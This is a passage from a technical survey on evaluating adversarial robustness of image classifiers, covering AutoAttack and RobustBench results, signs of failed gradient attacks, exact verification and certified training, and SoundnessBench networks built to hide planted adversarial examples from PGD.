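where the maximum runs over the wrong classes, and s_(1) and s_(3) are the highest and third-highest scores. (The targeted version replaces the maximum with the score of the target class and adjusts the denominator.) Multiplying all the scores by a constant changes neither the predictions nor this ratio, so a network can't weaken the attack just by having large scores.

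Changing the loss lowered accuracy more than changing the step-size rule. The best fixed-step PGD on cross-entropy left an average accuracy of 54.84% across 43 networks. Auto-PGD left 54.00% on the same loss and 48.53% on the rescaled margin.

### More than 50 networks retested

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from recent papers. Accuracy was lower than reported for all but one, by more than 10 points in 13 cases and by more than 30 in 8. The exception was the network that Qin and colleagues trained with a linearity penalty. Its original test used 180 restarts of 200 steps each, and AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of that result with far less computation. Accuracy under AutoAttack was also lower than reported for all nine randomised defences, by more than 10 points for seven of them.

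The table shows six of the deterministic networks. The ones by Pang and colleagues and by Xiao and colleagues lost most of their reported robustness.

| Network | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, rescaled margin | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Reported before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Wong, CIFAR-10 | 45.90% | 43.22% | 43.74% | 53.32% | 43.21% | 46.06% |
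| Qin, CIFAR-10 | 55.70% | 52.85% | 53.28% | 60.01% | 52.84% | 52.81% |
| Mądry, MNIST | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% | 89.62% |
| Pang, CIFAR-10 | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
| Xiao, CIFAR-10 | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

On Pang and colleagues' network, Auto-PGD left accuracy at 89.48% when it used cross-entropy but reduced it to zero when it used the rescaled margin. On Xiao and colleagues' network, FAB found no adversarial examples, and random search did much better than any gradient attack. Across all 49 networks, Auto-PGD on the rescaled margin was never more than 12 points behind the best of the four attacks, while each of the other three was at least 59 points behind on some network.

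On the adversarially trained networks in the first three rows, the three gradient attacks are within about three points of each other, and combining all four attacks improves on the best one by at most 0.24 points. This agreement could mean that few adversarial examples remain to be found, or that all four attacks have the same weakness. For one MNIST network, a verifier had already proved 93.32% of the test images safe. AutoAttack found no adversarial example for 93.96%, so it missed one on at most 0.64% of the images.

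Croce and Hein describe AutoAttack as a minimum test that every new defence should pass. They had to adapt it for randomised defences by averaging each gradient over 20 runs and leaving out the FAB attack.

### RobustBench and newer attacks

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Its main category is CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, for which *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 networks. It also counts 20 for ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10, 38 for CIFAR-100 and 30 for ImageNet. The main category's entries date from 2018 to 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists a very large network by Bartoldson and colleagues as first. Scores have risen considerably. Mahmood and colleagues cite a robust accuracy of 70.69% for a recent CIFAR-10 defence, compared with 44.04% for the network of Mądry and colleagues.

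The leaderboard accounts for the possibility that AutoAttack is too weak. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the leaderboard lists each network's accuracy under AutoAttack next to its best known accuracy, which is the lowest that any attack has achieved.

Small changes to AutoAttack make little difference on leading networks. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* left out FAB, cut the steps from 100 to 40, and got accuracies about 0.5 points above the leaderboard's. Plain PGD is a much poorer substitute for AutoAttack on some networks trained with single-step attacks. For one of these, *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports 51.31% accuracy under 50-step PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack, a gap three times as large as the one for the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues.

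In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) present the strongest recent challenge to AutoAttack. They use minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, as FAB does, instead of fixing ε. One run therefore estimates robust accuracy at every ε. For each image, they record the smallest successful perturbation found by any attack in a large pool. They call the resulting curve of accuracy against ε the attack frontier.

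Running the whole pool takes a lot of computation, so a greedy procedure selects a smaller set. It starts with no attacks and repeatedly gives more queries to whichever attack moves the set furthest toward the frontier per additional query. A query is one forward or backward pass through the network. Some attacks get only 100 or 200 queries because they rarely improve after that.

Scionis and colleagues tested the selected sets on 13 defences not used in the selection. For ℓ∞ attacks, the sets matched or exceeded AutoAttack on up to 10 of the 13. For ℓ2 attacks, they did so on 12 with 4,000 queries per image, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566.

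The comparison behind these counts uses the area between curves over a range of ε, so an attack can win by finding smaller perturbations for images that AutoAttack also breaks. The counts therefore don't measure a gap in robust accuracy at 8/255. The frontier also depends on which attacks are in the pool. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes AttackBench, the benchmark behind this measure, which likewise scores each attack against the best result of all the attacks tested. An adversarial example that every attack in the pool misses doesn't affect any score.

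BETA did slightly worse than AutoAttack on nine strong networks, so it does not reveal a gap either. The available comparisons give no sign of a large, general overestimate of robustness on the leading networks, but their attacks could all miss the same adversarial examples.

### Signs of a failed attack

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists five results that should make a tester suspicious:

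- a one-step attack does better than an iterative one;
- an attack without access to the network's gradients does better than one with access;
- an attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some inputs;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed;
- a larger ε does not make the attack more successful.

Mahmood and colleagues' ballot-bubble classifiers clearly show two of these signs. The table gives the accuracy of two ResNet-20 networks when Auto-PGD uses cross-entropy as its loss and when it uses the difference between the two class scores. One network was trained on data that included ambiguous marks, and the other only on clearly filled and blank bubbles.

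| Training data and attack loss | 4/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With ambiguous marks, cross-entropy | 16.8% | 64.7% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| With ambiguous marks, score difference | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Clear marks only, cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Clear marks only, score difference | 100% | 99.5% | 92.1% | 50.0% | 0% |

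At a perturbation limit of 255/255, the attacker can replace any image with any other, so a working attack must reduce accuracy to zero. The attack using cross-entropy left accuracy at 64.4% on the first network and 100% on the second. On the first network, accuracy even rose as the limit increased, although every perturbation allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 16/255. The attack failed because tiny gradients were rounded to zero.

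Under the repaired attack, the first network had no robustness even at 4/255, while the second still scored 99.5% at 16/255. The second network's high score at small radii had therefore been roughly right, although the attack that produced it was broken. A failed sanity check shows that the attack is unreliable, and a better attack is then needed to determine whether the network is robust.

Transferred attacks, which use perturbations taken from a different network, provide another check. They should be less effective than attacking the target directly. This was true of the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, which kept 64.2% accuracy under transferred attack and 45.8% under direct attack. With thermometer encoding, however, perturbations from an ordinary adversarially trained network reduced accuracy to 67%, while the direct attack used by the defence's designers reduced it only to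 80%. The designers' own results therefore suggested that their direct attack was too weak, and a repaired attack later reduced accuracy to 30%.

When another attack beats PGD by only a small margin, the result is harder to interpret. Mosbach and colleagues also ran SPSA, which estimates gradients from the network's outputs. On MNIST it reduced the accuracy of the network with logit squeezing to 54.1%, compared with 70.6% for default PGD, and that network was indeed almost defenceless. But SPSA also beat default PGD on the adversarially trained network, reducing accuracy to 92.9% rather than 95.2%. PGD with larger steps reduced it to 92.7%, so SPSA's advantage on that network mostly reflected a badly chosen step size for PGD.

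The drop in accuracy from restarting an attack measures how much a single run depends on luck. On MNIST, going from one start to 10,000 lowered accuracy by 34 points for logit squeezing and by 4.7 points for adversarial training. A large drop shows that the single-start accuracy was too high, and if accuracy is still falling as restarts are added, the latest figure is probably too high as well. The absence of a drop is weaker evidence that the figure is right, because restarts don't help when adversarial examples can be reached only from a tiny part of the perturbation ball.

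*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) showed that a defence can pass all five tests and still depend on masking. The defence was parametric noise injection, which adds random noise inside the network and adjusts the amount during training. In the defence's original paper, the five tests had found no signs of masking. Popovic and colleagues added the noise to an adversarially trained ResNet-50 for 100 ImageNet classes, and at ε = 4/255 one version raised accuracy under ten-step PGD from 50.94% to 60.38%. When the attack averaged 25 gradients at each step, accuracy fell to 42.62%, below that of the network without noise. They recommend adding averaged gradients to the checklist, and warn that even the longer list may not catch every case.

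### Smooth loss curves

Testers sometimes also check how the loss changes during a PGD attack, and take a smooth rise that levels off as a sign that the attack is working. The two networks in *Geometry Is Not Robustness* were trained to classify Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, one against PGD at ε = 0.1 and the other at ε = 0.2. Their loss curves were both smooth and ended at almost the same level, but under PGD at ε = 0.2 the first network's accuracy was 8.35% and the second's was 68.24%.

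The curves come from attacks at ε = 0.1, where the two networks had accuracies of 72.98% and 75.26%, so similar losses are unsurprising and the contrast is less striking than it seems. The experiment shows that a smooth curve at one radius does not predict robustness at a larger one, but not that a strong and a weak network can have the same curve at the radius where their robustness differs.

The consistency of the gradient was no better as a guide to robustness. At the start of the attack, the average cosine between successive gradients was 0.758 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at 0.2. Judging robustness by steady gradients would have favored the network trained at 0.1, which failed on more than 90% of the test images at the larger radius.

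## Exact verification and certified training

Each stronger attack lowers the estimate of a classifier's robust accuracy, but no attack can establish that the estimate has reached the true value. A complete verifier can determine the true value because, given enough time, it either returns an adversarial example or proves that the perturbation set contains none. Researchers have used such verifiers to count the adversarial examples that PGD misses, though mostly on networks that are small or whose training made them easy to verify.

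### Turning a network into cases

A ReLU network is a linear function of its input for as long as none of its units switches on or off. Verifiers rely on this, and a network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to show how:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), f = 2.5 − h₁ − h₂.

Here f is the margin, the original input is (0, 0), and the attacker may set each coordinate to anything from −1 to 1.

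Interval bound propagation gives a quick but loose bound. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) describes each layer's inputs by a centre c and a radius r. The layer's outputs lie within |W|r of Wc + b, where W holds the weights, |W| their absolute values and b the biases. In the example the centre is 0 and the radius is 1, so x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ each lie within 1 + 1 = 2 of zero. After the ReLU, each lies between 0 and 2. The two units can therefore subtract at most 4, so f is at least −1.5.

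This neither proves the network robust nor produces an adversarial example. The bound is loose because h₁ reaches 2 only at (1, 1) and h₂ only at (1, −1), so no single input makes both equal 2.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, encode each ReLU exactly. Suppose a unit's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. Its output h then satisfies

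h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l·(1 − a), where a is 0 or 1.

If a = 0, the first and third constraints force h to be 0, and the second then requires z to be at most 0. If a = 1, the second and fourth force h to equal z, and the first requires z to be at least 0. The rest of the network is already linear, so a standard solver can search for a point in the perturbation set where a wrong class outscores the correct one, or prove that none exists.

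To avoid trying every combination of zeros and ones, the solver first lets each a take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear programme. In the example, each h is then at most (z + 2)/2, so h₁ + h₂ is at most x₁ + 2, which is at most 3, and f is at least −0.5. This bound is tighter than −1.5 but still isn't a proof, so the solver splits the problem on the first unit.

With the first unit off, h₁ is 0 and h₂ is at most 2, so f is at least 0.5. With it on, the bound is still −0.5, so the solver also splits on the second unit. If the second unit is off, f is 2.5 − (x₁ + x₂), which is at least 0.5. If both are on, f is 2.5 − 2x₁, which is also at least 0.5. These three cases cover every input the attacker can choose, so there is no adversarial example. If the constant were 1.5 instead of 2.5, the margin at (1, 0), where both units are on, would be −0.5, and the solver would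 return an adversarial example.

Other verifiers organise the same search as branch and bound. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023) describes how they use a fast bounding method to try to prove each case safe and an adversarial attack to try to break it, then split the cases that neither settles. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the best tools now do this on GPUs with linear bounds that are tighter than interval bounds.

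The number of cases can double with every unit that might switch. A unit whose input is certain to stay positive or to stay negative needs no variable a, so tight values of l and u save a lot of work. Tjeng and colleagues compute interval bounds first, then solve linear programmes only for the units whose inputs could still take either sign under those bounds. On one MNIST network, their verifier took 3.5 seconds per image on average. When they replaced l and u with limits symmetric about zero, as several earlier verifiers did, the average rose to 4,598 seconds.

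### The adversarial examples that PGD missed

That MNIST network was the first for which anyone determined the exact error under attack at ε = 0.1. Tjeng and colleagues found an error for 4.38% of the test images and proved the rest safe. The network misclassifies 1.89% of the images without any attack, so the other 2.49% had an adversarial example in the strict sense. PGD raised the error only to 4.11%, so it missed an adversarial example on 0.27% of the images, or 11% of those that had one.

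The table gives the results for all eleven networks. "Bound" means that training minimised a certified bound based on linear programming, except for one network marked "SDP", whose bound came from semidefinite programming. The exact error is a range where the verifier reached its 1,200-second limit on some images. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the share of vulnerable images that PGD missed, counting only images that the network classifies correctly without an attack.

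| Network | Training | ε | Clean error | PGD error | Exact error | Missed by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, large convolutional | Bound | 0.1 | 1.19% | 2.62% | 2.73–2.74% | at least 7% |
| MNIST, small convolutional | Bound | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| MNIST, small convolutional | PGD | 0.1 | 0.96% | 4.10% | 4.21–7.21% | at least 3% |
| MNIST, two hidden layers | PGD | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 12% |
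| MNIST, one hidden layer | SDP | 0.1 | 4.18% | 11.51% | 14.36–30.81% | at least 28% |
| MNIST, small convolutional | Bound | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| MNIST, large convolutional | Bound | 0.3 | 11.16% | 19.70% | 24.12–24.19% | at least 34% |
| MNIST, small convolutional | Bound | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| MNIST, small convolutional | Bound | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |
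| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | Bound | 2/255 | 39.14% | 48.23% | 49.84–50.20% | at least 15% |
| CIFAR-10, residual | Bound | 8/255 | 72.93% | 76.52% | 77.29–77.60% | at least 18% |

PGD missed some adversarial examples on every network. At ε = 0.1 the effect on accuracy was usually small, less than one percentage point on both networks for which an exact figure is available. The effect grew with the radius. On the small convolutional MNIST networks trained on a bound, the share that PGD missed rose from 11% at ε = 0.1 to 43% at ε = 0.4. At ε = 0.4, robust accuracy measured with PGD was 60.78%, while the true figure was 51.02%.

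In an appendix, Tjeng and colleagues give one reason PGD misses some adversarial examples. They sorted the vulnerable MNIST images by the size of the smallest perturbation that causes an error, and recorded how often PGD succeeded from a single random start. PGD nearly always found an adversarial example when that perturbation was small, but its success rate fell sharply as the perturbation approached ε.

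Their explanation is that PGD succeeds only if it starts in the basin of attraction of an adversarial example, meaning the set of starting points from which the gradient leads there. If the nearest error is close to the edge of the ball, less of the ball is likely to be misclassified, and the basin is likely to be smaller. But in a linear two-class network, every starting point leads to the worst corner of the ball, however little of the ball is misclassified. The decline in PGD's success therefore indicates that these networks are nonlinear within the ball. Tjeng and colleagues add that someone could exploit PGD's weakness by training a network to have many adversarial examples at distances just below ε.

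The counts describe a basic PGD test, and a stronger one would have found some of the missing examples, as extra restarts did on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network. Nine of the eleven networks were also trained on a certified bound, so PGD's misses on them can't result from training that weakened PGD. Only the two PGD-trained networks give direct evidence on whether adversarial training hides adversarial examples from its own attack. On the one with an exact figure, PGD missed 12% of the vulnerable images, close to the 11% it missed on the small convolutional network trained on a bound at the same radius. The two networks differ in design, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that PGD training made the attack much worse. On the other PGD-trained network, PGD could have missed anywhere from 3% to 50% of the vulnerable images.

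### Units that might switch

The range for that second network is wide because the network was much harder to verify. It has the same design as the small convolutional network trained on a bound, with 4,804 ReLU units, but verification took an average of 136 seconds per image, compared with 3.5 for the network trained on a bound. Tjeng and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of units that might switch between active and inactive within the perturbation set. That number averaged 546 per image for the PGD-trained network and 121 for the one trained on a bound.

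The 546 units allow 2⁵⁴⁶ combinations, or about 10¹⁶⁴, but the bounds rule out nearly all of them. On the PGD-trained network, the solver explored an average of 750 cases per image and needed no splitting for at least half the images. The three-point range comes from the images that remained unresolved after 20 minutes.

The total number of units matters much less than the number that might switch. The residual network in the table has 107,496 units, but the solver timed out on only 0.31% of images because fewer than 2% of the units might switch. However, that network classifies only 27% of unperturbed images correctly.

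An image that the verifier leaves unresolved does not necessarily have an adversarial example that PGD missed. The network trained with semidefinite programming had an exact error under attack between 14.36% and 30.81%. Tjeng and colleagues set the smallest 80% of its first-layer weights and 25% of its output weights to zero, and rescaled the others. The clean error rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%, while the range for the error under attack narrowed to between 15.03% and 18.26%. These figures don't establish the original network's exact error, because pruning changed the network, but they suggest that most of the original 16-point gap arose because the network was hard to verify, not because PGD had missed adversarial examples.

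### Training on a certified bound

Certified training makes a network easier to verify by including a certified bound, usually computed from intervals, in the training loss. Researchers start with a perturbation radius of zero and gradually raise it to the target to keep training stable.

The two-unit network above shows why this reduces accuracy. Its true lowest margin is 0.5, which gives a robust loss of 0.47, below the 0.69 at which an error becomes possible. Its interval bound is −1.5, which gives a certified bound of 1.70, so training on the bound will keep changing a network that is already robust. One way to fix the bound is to halve the weights of both hidden units. Each unit is then at most 1, the interval bound on the margin rises to 0.5, and interval arithmetic alone proves the network safe. However, the output's range also shrinks from 2 to 1, and a network that must respond weakly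 to small changes is less able to tell similar images apart.

De Palma and colleagues explain that training on tighter bounds often produces a worse network, because tighter bounds tend to make the loss harder to minimise. The leading methods all use interval bounds, even though these are among the loosest available.

Those methods soften the cost by mixing the bound with an attack. MTL-IBP, one of three mixtures that De Palma and colleagues propose, minimises

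(1 − α)·(attack loss) + α·(certified bound),

with α between 0 and 1. At α = 0 this is adversarial training, and at α = 1 it is training on interval bounds alone. On the two-unit network, an attack that finds the worst point gives an attack loss of 0.47, so the mixture is 1.09 at α = 0.5 and 0.49 at α = 0.01. De Palma and colleagues found the best trade-offs on CIFAR-10 at an α between 0.001 and 0.01 for ε = 2/255, and around 0.5 for ε = 8/255.

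The second term limits how far training can lower the loss by weakening its own attack. Cross-entropy is never negative, so the certified bound is at most the mixed loss divided by α. At α = 0.5, a mixed loss below 0.34 on an image proves that it has no adversarial example, however weak the attack was. At α = 0.005, the mixed loss would have to be below 0.0034. This argument therefore guarantees little when α is small, and a verifier must establish robustness after training.

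Verification also makes the choice of training attack less risky, because a weak attack cannot inflate verified accuracy. For all but the smaller CIFAR-10 radius, De Palma and colleagues trained with an attack that takes one large gradient step from a random start. FGSM training with such steps can collapse to zero accuracy under PGD, but their MTL-IBP network for ε = 8/255 had a verified accuracy of 35.44%.

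The mixture improved clean accuracy considerably over interval bounds alone. At ε = 2/255, the best reported network trained on interval bounds alone had 68.06% clean and 56.18% verified accuracy, while MTL-IBP reached 80.11% clean and 63.24% verified. The gains were smaller at 8/255, where clean accuracy rose from 48.94% to 53.35% and verified accuracy from 34.97% to 35.44%.

A mixed surrogate loss can train a good network without accurately estimating the true robust loss. De Palma and colleagues used branch and bound to compute a tight upper limit on the robust loss of their trained networks. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, the networks with the best balance of clean and worst-case loss were trained with losses above this limit, while at 8/255 the best networks were trained with losses below it.

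### The 2026 competition networks

Results on six recent networks show how closely a verifier can now determine true robust accuracy. Kaulen trained the networks with MTL-IBP and contributed them to the 2026 verification competition. CNN-7 is a convolutional network with seven layers, and the wide version has more units in each layer. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which later won the competition, had 1,000 seconds for each of the 10,000 test images.

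Every image ends up in one of three groups: proved safe, shown to be misclassified somewhere in the ball, or timed out. True robust accuracy is therefore at least the certified accuracy and at most the certified accuracy plus the timeouts. (This assumes that the verifier contains no bugs.)

| Data set and ε | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | True robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
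| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49–36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60–35.92% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.81–30.17% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 28.35–32.36% |

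At 8/255, undiscovered adversarial examples could lower CNN-7's accuracy by at most 1.34 points from the top of its range. For comparison, the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network under AutoAttack was 3 points below the robust accuracy originally reported. At 2/255 the ranges are much wider. The wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but its range contains the other network's entire range, so it could be either more or less robust.

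Results for comparable networks suggest that strong attacks miss few adversarial examples on these networks. On the CIFAR-10 network that Melis and colleagues trained partly on a certified bound for 8/255, AutoAttack failed to find an existing adversarial example for at most 0.85% of images.

The agreement is even closer on MNIST. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark for certified training, lists accuracy under attack beside certified accuracy at ε = 0.1. The table shows five methods that train on interval bounds, alone or combined with other techniques, and one network trained with PGD.

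| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 98.87% | 98.27% | 98.26% |
| CROWN-IBP | 98.94% | 98.23% | 98.21% |
| SABR | 99.08% | 98.47% | 98.40% |
| TAPS | 99.16% | 98.58% | 98.52% |
| STAPS | 99.11% | 98.50% | 98.47% |
| PGD | 99.47% | 98.97% | about 0% |

For the first five networks, the attack missed adversarial examples on at most 1 to 7 of the 10,000 test images, depending on the network. The PGD-trained network is more accurate with and without an attack, but the verifier couldn't certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each, so the network's true robust accuracy could be 98.97% or far lower.

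The competition tested PGD against complete verifiers more directly. Kaulen chose 60 images across the six networks to cover a range of verification times, including 18 on which verification had timed out. One entrant, SuperSimple, runs PGD and then tries to prove the image safe with linear bounds, without splitting the problem into cases. It found adversarial examples for 11 of the 60 images, as many as any other tool. α,β-CROWN also found 11, proved 27 images safe and left 22 unresolved.

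This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because branch-and-bound verifiers also use attacks to find adversarial examples. When all these attacks miss an example, the verifier tends to time out instead of reporting it. Any such examples would be perturbed versions of the 22 unresolved images.

PGD did worse on ACAS Xu, a set of small networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each network has five inputs and 300 hidden units. Three tools settled all 186 questions about these networks, proving 139 properties and finding violations of 47. SuperSimple found only 38 of these violations. The questions concern safety properties rather than small changes to an image, but the results show that a simple gradient search can miss errors even when the input has only five coordinates.

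Kaulen and colleagues note that researchers in this field commonly choose training settings by their results on the test set. When Kaulen's group chose the settings on separate validation images instead, the trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy were always worse. The proofs for individual test images remain valid, but the reported certified accuracies overstate how well the methods would do on new images.

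Kaulen and colleagues also found that progress at 8/255 has largely stalled. With careful tuning, training on interval bounds alone came close to the newer methods there and was among the best when clean accuracy had priority. The clean accuracies in the table are still low compared with those from adversarial training. At 8/255, CNN-7's clean accuracy is 30 points lower than that of the network Qin and colleagues trained with eight-step PGD, although their network was also much larger.

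### Large adversarially trained networks

Nobody has produced comparable ranges for the large networks at the top of the robustness leaderboards. Finding the lowest margin in a ball is NP-hard, so every known method must check exponentially many cases in the worst case. Certified training keeps most networks far from the worst case by reducing the number of units that might switch and keeping the bounds tight. Adversarial training lowers the loss only at the points its attack reaches and does not directly tighten the bounds. Loose bounds in one layer widen the ranges in the next, so in a deep network the verifier may have to split on a very large number of units to prove anything.

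Longer time limits are unlikely to help much. If every image in a test set of 10,000 timed out after 1,000 seconds, checking one network would take 116 days on a single machine without verifying any image. Even for networks trained to be verifiable, Kaulen and colleagues found the same set of best trade-offs on CIFAR-10 after cutting the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image. The shorter limit reduced the verification time for their MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 from 1,311 hours to 208.

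In 2023, the best verified accuracy on ImageNet was far below the best accuracy under attack. De Palma and colleagues cite an accuracy of 57.70% under attack at ε = 4/255 for an adversarially trained network. The best verified accuracy before their work was 9.54%, at a quarter of that radius and on smaller versions of the images. They raised it to 13.30%. These accuracies come from different networks, so the gap doesn't measure how many adversarial examples the attacks missed.

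Attacks and proofs agree closely on certified networks, but this doesn't imply that they agree on adversarially trained ones, because a low attack loss, unlike a low certified bound, doesn't rule out adversarial examples that PGD fails to find. The PGD-trained network for which Tjeng and colleagues give an exact count has only 400 hidden units.

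## Networks built to hide adversarial examples from PGD

When an attack finds no adversarial example and a verifier times out, it is unclear whether one exists. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, removed this doubt by choosing the adversarial examples in advance. They trained small networks to misclassify those examples but correctly classify the points PGD reached. Strong attacks missed 206 of the 260 chosen examples.

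These networks were built to test verifiers. If a verifier reports that a ball is safe and no attack finds an error there, the result is hard to disprove. In a 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported proofs of every property in a set of tests on vision transformers, but this result later turned out to be unsound. If a verifier reports that a ball containing a planted error is safe, the verifier certainly has a bug.

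### A loss with two parts

Each network learned to classify 20 random inputs with random labels of 0 or 1. Each input had 10, 25 or 75 coordinates between −1 and 1. The attacker could change each coordinate by up to ε, which was 0.2 or 0.5. The balls of allowed points around the inputs did not overlap. Zhou and colleagues planted an error in the balls around ten of the inputs and none in the other ten. Each error was at a random point x* near a corner of the ball, where every coordinate differed from the input's by 98% to 100% of ε.

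The training loss is the sum of a planting term and an adversarial term. The planting term is the average over the ten planted points of

max(0, m(x*) + 0.01),

where m is the margin. It reaches zero once the wrong class leads by 0.01, so training has no reason to increase the lead further. Cross-entropy would keep increasing it, and Zhou and colleagues found that a large lead makes the error easier for attacks to find. (Their printed formula takes the correct class's score at the original input instead of at x*. This is apparently a slip, since they want the network to be wrong at x*.)

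The adversarial term is the usual cross-entropy at the points PGD returns with up to 150 restarts of up to 150 steps each. Ordinary adversarial training uses only the newest perturbation of each input. Zhou and colleagues found that training on that perturbation often made the network misclassify points it had previously learned, so they kept the perturbations from the last 300 passes through the data and averaged the loss over them. The network must therefore classify up to 6,000 attacked points correctly while misclassifying ten planted ones.

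Both changes were necessary. The table shows how many of the ten planted examples stayed hidden, averaged over five training runs of a network with one convolutional layer.

| ε and number of inputs | Window of 1 | Window of 10 | Window of 100 | Window of 300 | Window of 300, no margin term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 25 inputs | 0 | 0 | 4.0 | 6.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.2, 75 inputs | 0 | 0 | 8.0 | 10.0 | 1.2 |
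| 0.5, 25 inputs | 0 | 0 | 3.6 | 7.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.5, 75 inputs | 0 | 0 | 6.6 | 5.8 | 0 |

### Five million gradient steps per input

Zhou and colleagues tested the finished networks with AutoAttack and with PGD using 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps, or five million gradient steps per input. AutoAttack's rescaled margin needs at least three classes, so that part cannot have run in its usual form on these two-class networks. They counted a planted example as hidden only if the attacks found no error anywhere in its ball.

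The 26 networks included convolutional networks, fully connected networks and small vision transformers. Each network misclassified all ten of its planted points. In 22 networks, at least seven of the ten stayed hidden. The other four networks, all trained at ε = 0.2, hid four, one, one and none.

A mismatch between cross-entropy and classification error cannot explain these misses, because it requires at least three classes and these networks have only two. The attack loss on one of these networks can be close to zero, but the robust loss averaged over its 20 inputs is at least 0.346. This is because half of the balls around those inputs contain an error, and the loss at an error is at least 0.693.

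The planted examples lie very close to correctly classified points. Zhou and colleagues ran PGD in reverse on two networks, starting at each planted example and searching for the nearest correctly classified point. The average distance was 0.00026 on a convolutional network with ε = 0.5 and 0.00073 on a vision transformer with ε = 0.2. The true distances may be smaller, since PGD might not have found the nearest point.

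Distances this small help explain why sign-based PGD fails, since it often ends at a corner of the ball. At ε = 0.5, a planted example can be up to 0.01 from the nearest corner in each coordinate, which is almost 40 times 0.00026. An attack that reached exactly the right corner could still find a correct classification there. Random guessing would do no better, since a region that extends only 0.00026 in every direction fills about one part in 10⁸² of a 25-dimensional ball. (The real region could be longer in some directions.)

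### What the verifiers found

Zhou and colleagues then gave several verifiers 100 seconds per input, and the verifiers' own searches found a few of the hidden examples. The published percentages imply that one version of α,β-CROWN found 10 of the 206, seven of them on a single network. On one network, the share that α,β-CROWN found varied between 55.6% and 66.7% depending on the random seed, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the random starts of its PGD attack. Some planted examples were therefore hidden only from particular runs or implementations of PGD.

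The tests also exposed false proofs, which can make certified accuracy unreliable. On two networks that use average pooling, a layer that replaces patches of values with their means, the verifiers α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT declared balls safe even though they contained planted errors. Both verifiers rely on a software library written for patches that each start where the previous one ends. When patches overlapped or left gaps, the library computed wrong bounds without warning. Its developers fixed the bug. The 2023 version of Marabou gave 29 false proofs on three other networks, and the cause remains unknown.

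A benchmark with planted adversarial examples can still miss bugs in verifiers. Zhou and colleagues deliberately made α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT unsound by shrinking their bounds towards the values at the original input. On the four networks they tried, neither tool gave a false proof until the bounds had shrunk by at least 26%, although the planted points are so close to the edge of the ball that shrinking ε by just over 2% excludes them. Smaller errors probably went unnoticed because these networks are hard to verify, so even a faulty verifier usually times out before reporting a proof.

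### Evidence about ordinary adversarial training

SoundnessBench shows that a network trained by gradient descent, partly on PGD's own output, can contain adversarial examples that a much stronger PGD attack misses. The functions in earlier sections also defeat PGD, but they were built by hand rather than trained. Training on PGD's output helped hide the examples in SoundnessBench, because whenever PGD found an error in a ball, training corrected the network there and kept that point in the loss for the next 300 passes.

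However, the planting term forces an error to exist. Ordinary adversarial training has no such term, so it might remove errors entirely instead of shrinking them until PGD misses them. The results with a window of 1 are mildly reassuring, because that setup is ordinary adversarial training plus the planting term, and it produced no hidden errors in 20 runs. But those runs cover only one design, and Zhou and colleagues report that training without the window struggled to converge.

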